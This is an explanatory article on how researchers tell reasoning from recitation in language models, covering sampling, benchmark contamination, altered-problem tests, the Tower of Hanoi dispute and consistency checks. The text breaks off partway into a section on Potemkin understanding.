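# Telling reasoning from recitation in language models: consistency, repeated sampling and model judges

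## What reasoning and recitation are, and how a model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers fit it to a very large collection of writing, and it then answers questions by producing text one small piece at a time. Its answers are often correct and well argued in fields such as mathematics, law and programming. But correct answers can look identical even when they were produced in different ways. The model may have worked through the problem, or it may have reproduced a solution, or something close to one, from its training text. Somebody may also have generated many answers with the model and kept a good one.

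Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that depend on the particular problem and would change if the problem changed. Recitation means producing an answer from remembered text or a stored solution pattern, without working through the particular problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the two to students who both score 92% on an exam, one by thinking through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. A grader cannot tell the students apart from their marks alone. Language models are harder still to judge because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training text.

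### From scores to words

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and it has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step it processes the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why model outputs vary, set out how the scores become probabilities:

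$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. The probability of token $i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, and the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take a toy model with three words in its vocabulary and the text "The capital of Australia is".

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
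|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Sydney | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The scores are the same in both columns. Canberra's score is one point higher than Sydney's, which makes it 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more probable but never changes how the words rank.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. Sampling instead draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and looks up which word it corresponds to. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives Canberra, one from 0.665 up to 0.910 gives Sydney, and anything higher gives Melbourne. A sample is one complete answer drawn from the model for a given question. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually decodes greedily instead. Even then, two runs of a commercial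 model can differ, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, because small numerical details depend on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch, and because model versions change.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores for the next position. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so if the model picks "Sydney" by chance, it may go on to write a fluent paragraph defending that answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible twenty-token sequences, so a long word-for-word match with a training document is rarely a coincidence.

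This procedure does not mark an answer as reasoned or recited. A phrase that occurred thousands of times in the training text and a result that the model has just computed both come out as tokens with high scores, but the model arrives at those scores in different ways.

### Writing out the steps

A language model produces each new token with one forward pass, a fixed sequence of calculations. According to theoretical results by Merrill and Sabharwal, cited in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), the Transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. A model can get around this limit by writing out steps before its final answer, which is called a chain of thought. To multiply 37 by 24, for example, it can write that 37 × 20 is 740 and that 37 × 4 is 148. Both numbers are then part of the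 text it is processing, so it only has to add them.

At first, users got such steps by asking for them, with prompts like "think step by step". Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, receive further training to produce them, typically on curated examples of step-by-step solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a checkable answer is right. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf report, found that allowing more "thinking" tokens improved performance on hard mathematics and science questions.

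The presence or absence of written steps doesn't show whether a model reasoned or recited. Training text is full of worked solutions, and a model can recite the working along with the answer. Whether the written steps produced the answer is a separate question, with its own tests. Models can also answer correctly without written steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes models that sometimes gave the correct answer to problems from MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, with the written reasoning removed entirely. Either the models had computed the answer internally or they had memorized it. Internal computation is possible. In *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) trained models to replace written steps with fixed blocks of special tokens, which a model can process in one forward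 pass. Their method matched or exceeded earlier methods for reasoning without generated steps.

### Benchmarks and contamination

Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval has short programming problems with automatic tests. The usual result is a single figure, the share of correct answers.

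Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: a crawler copies the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions with solutions, a later training set imitates the benchmark's format, or a developer deliberately adds the questions to climb a leaderboard. New benchmarks do not stay clean for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies soon spread through repositories, forums and derivative datasets.

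*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searches very large text collections for exact matches, flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU and 32.6% of those in the science benchmark ARC-Challenge as contaminated in one widely used training corpus. Exact matching misses rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose or solve the same problem in other words. They found at least one for 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

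The presence of test items in the training data does not by itself show that a score is too high. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect with 2,048 families of programming tasks. Each task has four plausible values, and only a private key determines which is right. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the keys for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same items. Accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing when a model had not been trained on the key, and was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher when it had. A gain remained when Singh paraphrased the tasks. Since a model could not work out the key from the task, the whole gain is recall. The size of the gain is weak evidence about public benchmarks, because the training repeated each key record 32 times and real exposure varies.

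The definition of recitation has to cover more than remembered text, because a model may also reuse a stored solution pattern. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there. The gain looks like a stored solution pattern because it is too broad for memory of particular answers and, if the comparison holds, too narrow for a general skill.

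According to Angulo and colleagues, keeping test questions secret only prevents a model from training on the questions themselves. The training data may still contain the documents the questions were based on, reports of an event the model is asked to predict, or so many similar problems that the model can solve a new one with little reasoning. A model with access to tools may also find the answers during the test.

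### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, divide the ground into three, with an example from a benchmark for each.

- Memorization is the capacity to reproduce a previously observed sequence of tokens almost exactly, and it typically survives only small changes of wording. An MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who had never met the term could not derive it.
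- Comprehension is the use of learned associations between tokens, which holds up under paraphrase but involves no step-by-step deduction. A question in CommonsenseQA has Sammy wanting to go where the people are, and offers "populated areas" among the options. The association between the two phrases is enough.
- Reasoning is a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, through a chain of intermediate concepts. In an item from LogiQA, a report finds that a special programme for children aged three to five improved their later chances at school, and concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The task is to choose the option that exposes the flaw, namely that many of the children studied had already received some other education. Here one has to try each option against the argument.

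Nwadike and colleagues make the last definition precise. A solver moves through a series of states, chooses each step based on the current state, and stops when the state passes a test. Which steps it takes, and how many, depend on the problem. A procedure that always runs the same five steps is not a search in this sense, even if the steps are elaborate.

The definition is disputable, most obviously because it excludes quick valid inference. For example, if every drug on a list needs a prescription and this drug is on the list, then it needs a prescription. This inference involves no search and no decision about when to stop, yet the conclusion follows from the premises and would change with them. Nwadike and colleagues quote Descartes in support of their distinction, but the passage defines deduction as inferring something that follows necessarily from known propositions, which the drug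 example satisfies. The idea of search comes from their quotation from Locke. Dependence on the premises seems a more useful criterion for telling reasoning from recitation, since an experimenter can alter a premise and see whether the answer changes.

A single benchmark can also contain questions from more than one class. The same paper lists ReClor, a set of logic questions, as a source of both comprehension and reasoning items, and it draws examples of all three classes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. A question's class can change with the model's previous exposure to it or to similar questions. The LogiQA item requires reasoning only if it is new to the model, and Nwadike and colleagues note that after three school mathematics problems of a certain type, the fourth may still need working out, while after ten thousand, the next can be a matter of "muscle memory".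 Recitation therefore includes memorization and the part of comprehension that relies on such familiar patterns.

Recall and reasoning usually mix within one answer, too. Anyone who multiplies 37 by 24 on paper recalls that 7 × 4 is 28 and works out the rest. A network can also combine the two. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2022) on a small model trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The model formed a general method for the task while memorized pairs of questions and answers still interfered with it. Its performance on new sums improved fully only after a later phase of training removed the memorized pairs. While the model had both, the question of whether it reasoned or recited had no single answer.

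### How much a correct answer proves

A correct answer favours reasoning only as far as a reciter would probably have missed it. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

$$\frac{P(\text{reasoner} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{reciter} \mid \text{correct})} = \frac{P(\text{reasoner})}{P(\text{reciter})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{reasoner})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{reciter})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which contains all the evidence the answer provides. As an invented example, suppose the two hypotheses start out equally probable. On a familiar question, a reasoner is right 90% of the time and a reciter 80%, because the reciter has probably seen the question before. The ratio is 1.125, and one correct answer raises the probability of reasoning from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the question is altered so that the remembered answer is wrong, and the reasoner is right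 80% of the time and the reciter 10%. The ratio is then 8, and one correct answer raises the probability of reasoning from 50% to 89%.

A model would have to answer eighteen familiar questions correctly in a row to provide as much evidence of reasoning as that single answer to an altered one. Eighteen is an underestimate, because the calculation treats the questions as independent, and training data that contain one item of a benchmark quite likely contain many of the others. A high score on an old benchmark can therefore provide almost no evidence of reasoning, and adding more questions from the same source barely helps.

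With the same invented figures, a wrong answer to the altered question also counts as evidence, bringing the probability of reasoning down from 50% to 18%. That holds only if the alteration hasn't made the problem harder for a reasoner, for instance by introducing longer arithmetic. The ratio also assumes a single answer that wasn't selected from several. If somebody draws many samples and shows the best, a reciter is more likely to have a correct one among them, and the ratio moves back towards 1.

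### Ability, reliability and process

Arguments about model reasoning often fail to distinguish between whether a model can do a task, whether it does so reliably, and what process it uses. Evidence about one of these questions may not answer the others.

Psychologists call ability competence and distinguish it from performance on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a knowledgeable student who fails an exam because of nerves, and models can also fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability. Hu and Frank (2024), whom they cite, tested grammar by asking models which of two sentences was better, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so some failures on the explicit question came from the form of the test rather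 than a lack of grammatical knowledge.

Reliability concerns the whole spread of samples. The toy model above names Canberra in about two samples out of three at a temperature of 1, and every time under greedy decoding. Its scores are the same in both cases, so a setting outside the model changes its reliability without changing how it gets the answer. Reliability is also a poor guide to how a system gets its answers. A lookup table of memorized sums would always be right on the sums it holds and useless on all others, while a system with a sound general method for addition may sometimes make mistakes.

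In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence about how a model produces an answer. An investigator can observe the model's output, test what information its internal activity encodes, or intervene on that activity and see whether the output changes. Interventions give the strongest evidence, but they require access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so most such work concerns small models and narrow tasks. Finding that a model encodes some information does not show that the model uses it. Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that a single direction in a model's internal activity governs the interplay of reasoning and memorization, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recalled facts. But separating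 the questions does not establish how the model produced any particular answer. The weights of commercial models are mostly closed to outsiders, so nearly all the evidence about these models is behavioural, and its value depends on choosing questions that a model that was reciting would get wrong.

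## Tests with altered and unseen problems

### Ned Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly but has no intelligence. Its builders choose a maximum length for the conversation, such as an hour of typing. Only a finite number of conversations fit within that limit, so in principle the builders can list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever the person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

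Block's argument assumes that such a list is possible, that a machine with the list would reply as well as the people who wrote it, and that looking up a line takes no intelligence. If all three assumptions are true, good replies can't guarantee intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces them.

The most common objection is that nobody could build the table. If only ten tokens make sense at each position, a text of 100 tokens, about one paragraph, has 10<sup>100</sup> sensible forms, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, so this doesn't refute him. But it is useful for testing a real model, which has limited storage and so can't answer from a table if the questions come from a large enough set.

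Even an ordinary question can have too many versions for a model to store every answer. A word problem with six three-digit numbers has 900<sup>6</sup>, or about 5.3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, versions, which is about 53,000 for every weight in a model with ten trillion weights. The tester doesn't need to ask many of them. If a model had stored the answers to half the versions, its chance of getting ten random ones right by lookup would be 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. This holds only if the versions are drawn from the whole set, rather than from the few that are common in textbooks.

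A test of this kind rules out memorized answers but not a memorized method. A single method, such as "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third", can solve every version of a problem. To detect it, a tester has to change the problem so that the method gives a wrong result.

### Two opposite edits

Suppose a problem asks how many rolls are left after a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. The answer is 39. A tester can edit this invented problem in two ways. A paraphrase changes the wording but not the meaning, so the answer should stay at 39. A small change of meaning may leave nearly all the words in place, but the answer should change. With 5 trays, it is 51. If the baker bakes 9 more rolls instead of selling 9, it is 57, and the recipe "multiply and subtract" no longer works.

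Testing for recitation requires both a paraphrase and a change of meaning. A model that has memorized the answer may pass the paraphrase test, especially if its training text contained the problem in several wordings. A model that guesses will often change its answer when the meaning changes, but not to the right one. Repeating the old answer after the meaning changes is the clearest sign of recitation, while giving the correct new answer is the clearest sign of reasoning.

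### Changed rules and changed numbers

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of a task but kept its general procedure. People normally add in base 10, but the same method works in base 9. There, 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. A model with a general method should manage both bases, while a model that relies on familiar sums will tend to write 83 in base 9 too.

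*Reasoning or Reciting?* used eleven tasks, each with a default and a counterfactual version. In one, the model had to run programs in a fictional language identical to Python except that it counted list positions from one instead of zero. In others, it had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with altered tuning, or draw inferences from premises that contradict common sense. Most tasks came with a comprehension check, a much easier question that shows whether the model has understood the new rule. For addition in base 9, the check asked for the number that follows a given one.

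GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually scored above chance on the counterfactual versions but consistently lower than on the default ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 mostly passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstood instructions explain little of its drop. Familiarity seems to explain more, since the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare.

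Wu and colleagues also found that as the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, and they attributed this to memorization. A well-practised procedure would explain it at least as well, since there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers and most probably never appeared in the training text. Performance on the default and counterfactual versions was also correlated, so some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

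A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, applied the smaller kind of edit to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated many versions of each. Scores varied between versions of the same problems and fell when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered some models' scores by up to 65%. This drop is good evidence of a stored pattern, because a model that habitually uses every number in a problem will also use the one in the irrelevant clause. The drop from changing the numbers is weaker evidence, because larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder.

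These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. The scores have dated more than the method, which three studies from 2026 apply to newer models.

### Old answers to new questions

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, the source of the earlier finding that models sometimes solve MGSM problems without written steps, also tested whether the models had memorized the answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved without written steps in at least one of ten samples, and made both edits to them in eleven languages. To change the meaning, they usually added 1 or 2 to a single number, and to paraphrase, they had another model reword the question without changing the numbers. The table gives the results for the largest of the three models they tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1.

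| Language | Old answer after a number change, without steps | The same, with steps | Correct after a paraphrase, without steps | The same, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

The model gave the original problem's answer to about a third of the altered English problems when it couldn't write out its steps, and less often when it could. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of both partial memorization and real computation.

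The figures overstate memorization in one respect, because about 10% of the altered problems still had their original answer when Liu and colleagues checked them with a separate model. For example, 30 eggs and 31 eggs both need three boxes of twelve. Among the English problems whose answer did change, the reasoning model gave the old answer only about 11% of the time when it wrote out its steps and about 24% when it didn't, assuming it got all the problems with unchanged answers right.

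Another limitation is that the figures count only how often the old answer came back, not how often the new answer was correct. A model that guessed a different number would look as free of memorization as one that solved the problem. The paraphrase results help, but a model can still recall a memorized answer when a problem is paraphrased. The case for computation would be stronger if the study had scored the altered problems against their new answers.

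In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did score the new answers. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. For every article they made ten fictitious versions, replacing people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They used rules to keep each version coherent. For example, if an article mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers also have to add up. The model is always given the document, so it can answer questions about a fictitious version by reading and reasoning.

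All nine models did worse on the twins. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, a statistically significant drop for every model. The largest drop for any single type of question was 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best results over all questions, but its accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78.

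Tighidet and colleagues then looked at the wrong answers. If a model had skipped the reasoning and recalled the real fact, its wrong answer about the fictitious document should match the right answer about the real one. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures on reasoning questions fit this pattern. Direct recall was therefore not the main way these models failed, although familiar content did help them.

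It is less clear what the familiar content helped with. All nine models also scored lower on questions that only required finding a stated fact in the document, six of them significantly. GPT-OSS 120B dropped 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 on the reasoning questions. At least part of the effect may come from reading unfamiliar names and numbers, before any reasoning starts. A model that correctly answers 92.30% of questions about invented facts cannot be relying on memory of the facts for most of those answers.

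The rate of old answers is much lower here than in the multilingual study, but the two rates measure different things. Tighidet and colleagues measured old answers as a share of failures. They also wrote new questions, so the models could have memorized the facts but were unlikely to have memorized the questions. Liu and colleagues measured old answers as a share of all altered problems, and chose the problems in a published benchmark that were most likely to be memorized.

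### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess offers a way to estimate how familiar a problem is to a model without seeing its training text, because large databases record which positions players have reached and how often. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to build three sets of 500 positions:

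- familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players;
- nearby positions, which arise after ten random moves by each side and do not occur in the database;
- unfamiliar positions, with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and used a chess engine to measure how much it worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. Legality is the more interesting measure because the rules are the same in every position, while good moves may be harder to find in some than in others. The table shows the share of legal moves.

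| Model | Familiar | Nearby | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same decline at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini proposed illegal moves in 51.6% of the unfamiliar positions, and Claude did so in 72.0%. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that models fail to apply the rules outside familiar positions.

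The paper's appendix weakens the case considerably. The side to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions but in only 0.4% of the familiar ones, or two positions out of 500. A player in check must deal with the check, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal, and the familiar set hardly tests this rule. Positions with a check account for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set, depending on the model. In unfamiliar positions without a check, the lowest rate of illegal moves was 0.9%, and the overall figures imply that this was GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Nearly all of that model's trouble with the rules, at that reasoning setting, therefore came from check. The other models still decline from nearby to unfamiliar positions when there is no check, but by less.

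Another problem with Claude's figure is that 200 of its 500 answers to unfamiliar positions hit the output length limit. The prompt asked for a move and a justification of at most three sentences in a fixed format, but Claude began these answers with free-form reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer as illegal if it was cut off before giving a legal move. Without the cut-off answers, 54.3% of answers were illegal, though the remaining positions may be easier.

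Pleiss and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as high in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. But the ratio grew because reasoning reduced the loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in unfamiliar ones, so it helped in both. The rise in legal moves from 35.0% to 87.6% in positions that no one could have memorized is also hard to explain as better recall.

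### Reasons for a lower score

In all these studies somebody has to get from a lower score to a claim about recitation. A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a model recites the answers to a share $m$ of the original problems and gets them all right. It works out the rest, and is correct with probability $a_0$. On the altered problems recitation is useless, so the model has to work out all of them and is correct with probability $a_1$. The drop in its score is then

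$$D = m(1 - a_0) + (a_0 - a_1)$$

When a model scores lower on altered problems than on the originals, the drop can come from recitation, from the altered problems being harder, or from both. Suppose the score falls from 90% to 80%. The model may have recited correct answers to half of the original problems and solved 80% of the rest by reasoning, as it did with the altered ones. Or it may have recited nothing, and the altered problems were harder. Both explanations produce the same two scores, so a tester can't tell from the scores alone which is true.

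A small drop is ambiguous as well. A model that recites every original problem but could have solved 97% of them anyway will lose only three points on the altered versions, because the test measures how much its score depends on recitation, not how often it recites.

It is often impossible to give an altered problem the same difficulty as the original. Wu and colleagues admit that base 11 adds a digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Their music task asked for a note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

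People also do worse when tasks become unfamiliar, but nobody takes this to mean that they were only reciting before. Chess experts, for instance, rely heavily on recognizing familiar groups of pieces. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could still solve the counterfactual tasks given enough time, but their study didn't test any people. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test human players either, but they cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for double checks on a board with letters in place of the usual symbols. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time. This shows that people can cope with unfamiliar notation, but not that they can cope with randomly placed pieces.

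Some of the test items are wrong. If the key has a wrong answer for 5% of the altered problems, even a perfect solver scores only 95%. Altering a problem can introduce such mistakes. Tighidet and colleagues had a language model draft their questions and answers, and human annotators had to correct almost half of them.

When a model scores lower on altered problems, the kind of error it makes is usually better evidence of recitation than the size of the drop. Harder arithmetic can cause many kinds of wrong answers, but it isn't especially likely to produce the answer to the original question. A tester can also write new problems that follow the ordinary rules and match the originals in difficulty. If the model does as badly on those as on the altered ones, the rule change did not cause the drop, and the originals were probably familiar.

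### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, showed how hard these inferences are. The study tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two were a checkers puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle.

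All the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues thought that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles were probably scarce on the web. If so, success depended on exposure to similar solutions rather than on the length of the task.

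The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen wrote it largely with the model Claude Opus and made three main objections. First, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted these cases as failures. Second, the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers, and models sometimes stop early, stating that they are doing so to limit length. Third, when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

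The objection about River Crossing is right, but it applies only to the larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved.

The objection about length is weaker than it first seemed. Lawsen's first version assumed that models had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, and he withdrew this after readers pointed out that they don't. At his corrected figure of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. He then argued that the models had stopped early by choice. That may be true of some answers, but it doesn't explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded in the first hundred or so moves.

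Accumulated error is another possible explanation. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right with the same high probability, independently of the others. The table shows the model's chance of a flawless solution.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
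| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% | 2% |

At 99% accuracy per move, the score collapses between five and ten disks even though the model never changes its method. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence that a model was reciting the small puzzles. The calculation also suggests that the algorithm in the prompt didn't help because the model already knew the method. But a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in puzzles of different sizes, and Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10.

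Lawsen's 15-disk program has a different weakness as evidence of reasoning, because a model can recite the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Asking for a program instead of the full list of 32,767 moves removed the problem of length, but it also made recitation much easier. Lawsen ran only a few trials and called them preliminary.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study split the Tower of Hanoi into short stages. At each stage the model received the current position and had to supply only the next few moves, so the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle. It still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, trouble began at four disks, and the pair often moved disks back and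 forth without progress. The short stages show that output limits were not the whole explanation, but they do not remove accumulated error, since the model still has to get 255 moves right to solve eight disks.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and the model reliably solved some with 100 pairs. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty because, with a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross and one can return, and repeating this works for any number of pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The model also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that holds two, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve, so that failure was not a general limit of reasoning models.

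The exchange is better evidence about reliability over long sequences than about recitation. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but at least one, the Tower of Hanoi, has a very famous solution. None of the three papers tested a small rule change, such as forbidding moves between two of the pegs, that would have made the usual solution wrong while keeping the puzzle short.

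### Unpublished and open problems

A tester can use a problem whose answer nobody has published instead of altering an old one. Mathematicians wrote difficult problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps most of them secret. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, had been about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. The model later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

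The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even problems written by experts are often faulty, and some answers previously marked wrong may have been correct.

Still, the 97.6% score is strong evidence that the model didn't just recite memorized answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason for caution, but Epoch kept some back. The score allows only about one mistake in 43 problems, so the model must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI hadn't seen. The score is weaker evidence about how the model found its answers. It may have relied on stored solution patterns, since a published technique can solve an unpublished problem. The benchmark also checks only the final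 answer, so a model can sometimes succeed with a plausible guess instead of a proof.

Some problems listed as open already have published solutions, which a model could find or remember, so open problems are a less clean test of reasoning than they seem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website listing these problems, replied that the claim was a serious misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

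Finding those papers was useful, as some were old or obscure enough for a specialist to have missed them. But it was literature search, and it gave no evidence that the model could have solved the problems itself. The mistake was easy to discover because the model pointed to the papers. It would have been much harder to discover if the model had reproduced a forgotten proof from its training text without naming the source. Before counting a solution to an open problem as reasoning, somebody has to search the literature for it, including older papers that state the same problem in different terms.

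## Consistency between explaining a concept and using it

Testing a model on altered or new problems requires someone who knows the right answers. A tester without an answer key can still check the model's internal consistency, meaning whether its answers to related questions can all be true together. This differs from checking agreement among samples, which compares repeated answers to a single question.

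If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of question pairs must therefore get at least 10% of its answers wrong. But consistent answers can still all be wrong. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables can define, write and recognize haiku in perfect agreement with that belief.

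Researchers commonly compare four kinds of answers:

- a definition of a concept and an attempt to use the concept;
- something the model has written and its own later verdict on it;
- a statement and its negation;
- a fact asked in both directions, such as who directed a film and which film that person directed.

The most direct check for recitation is to compare a model's definition of a concept with its use of that concept. The definition of a haiku probably appears thousands of times in the training text, but the model can't have been trained on a haiku written last week.

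### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the last word of the third line in a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out", and it supplied "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

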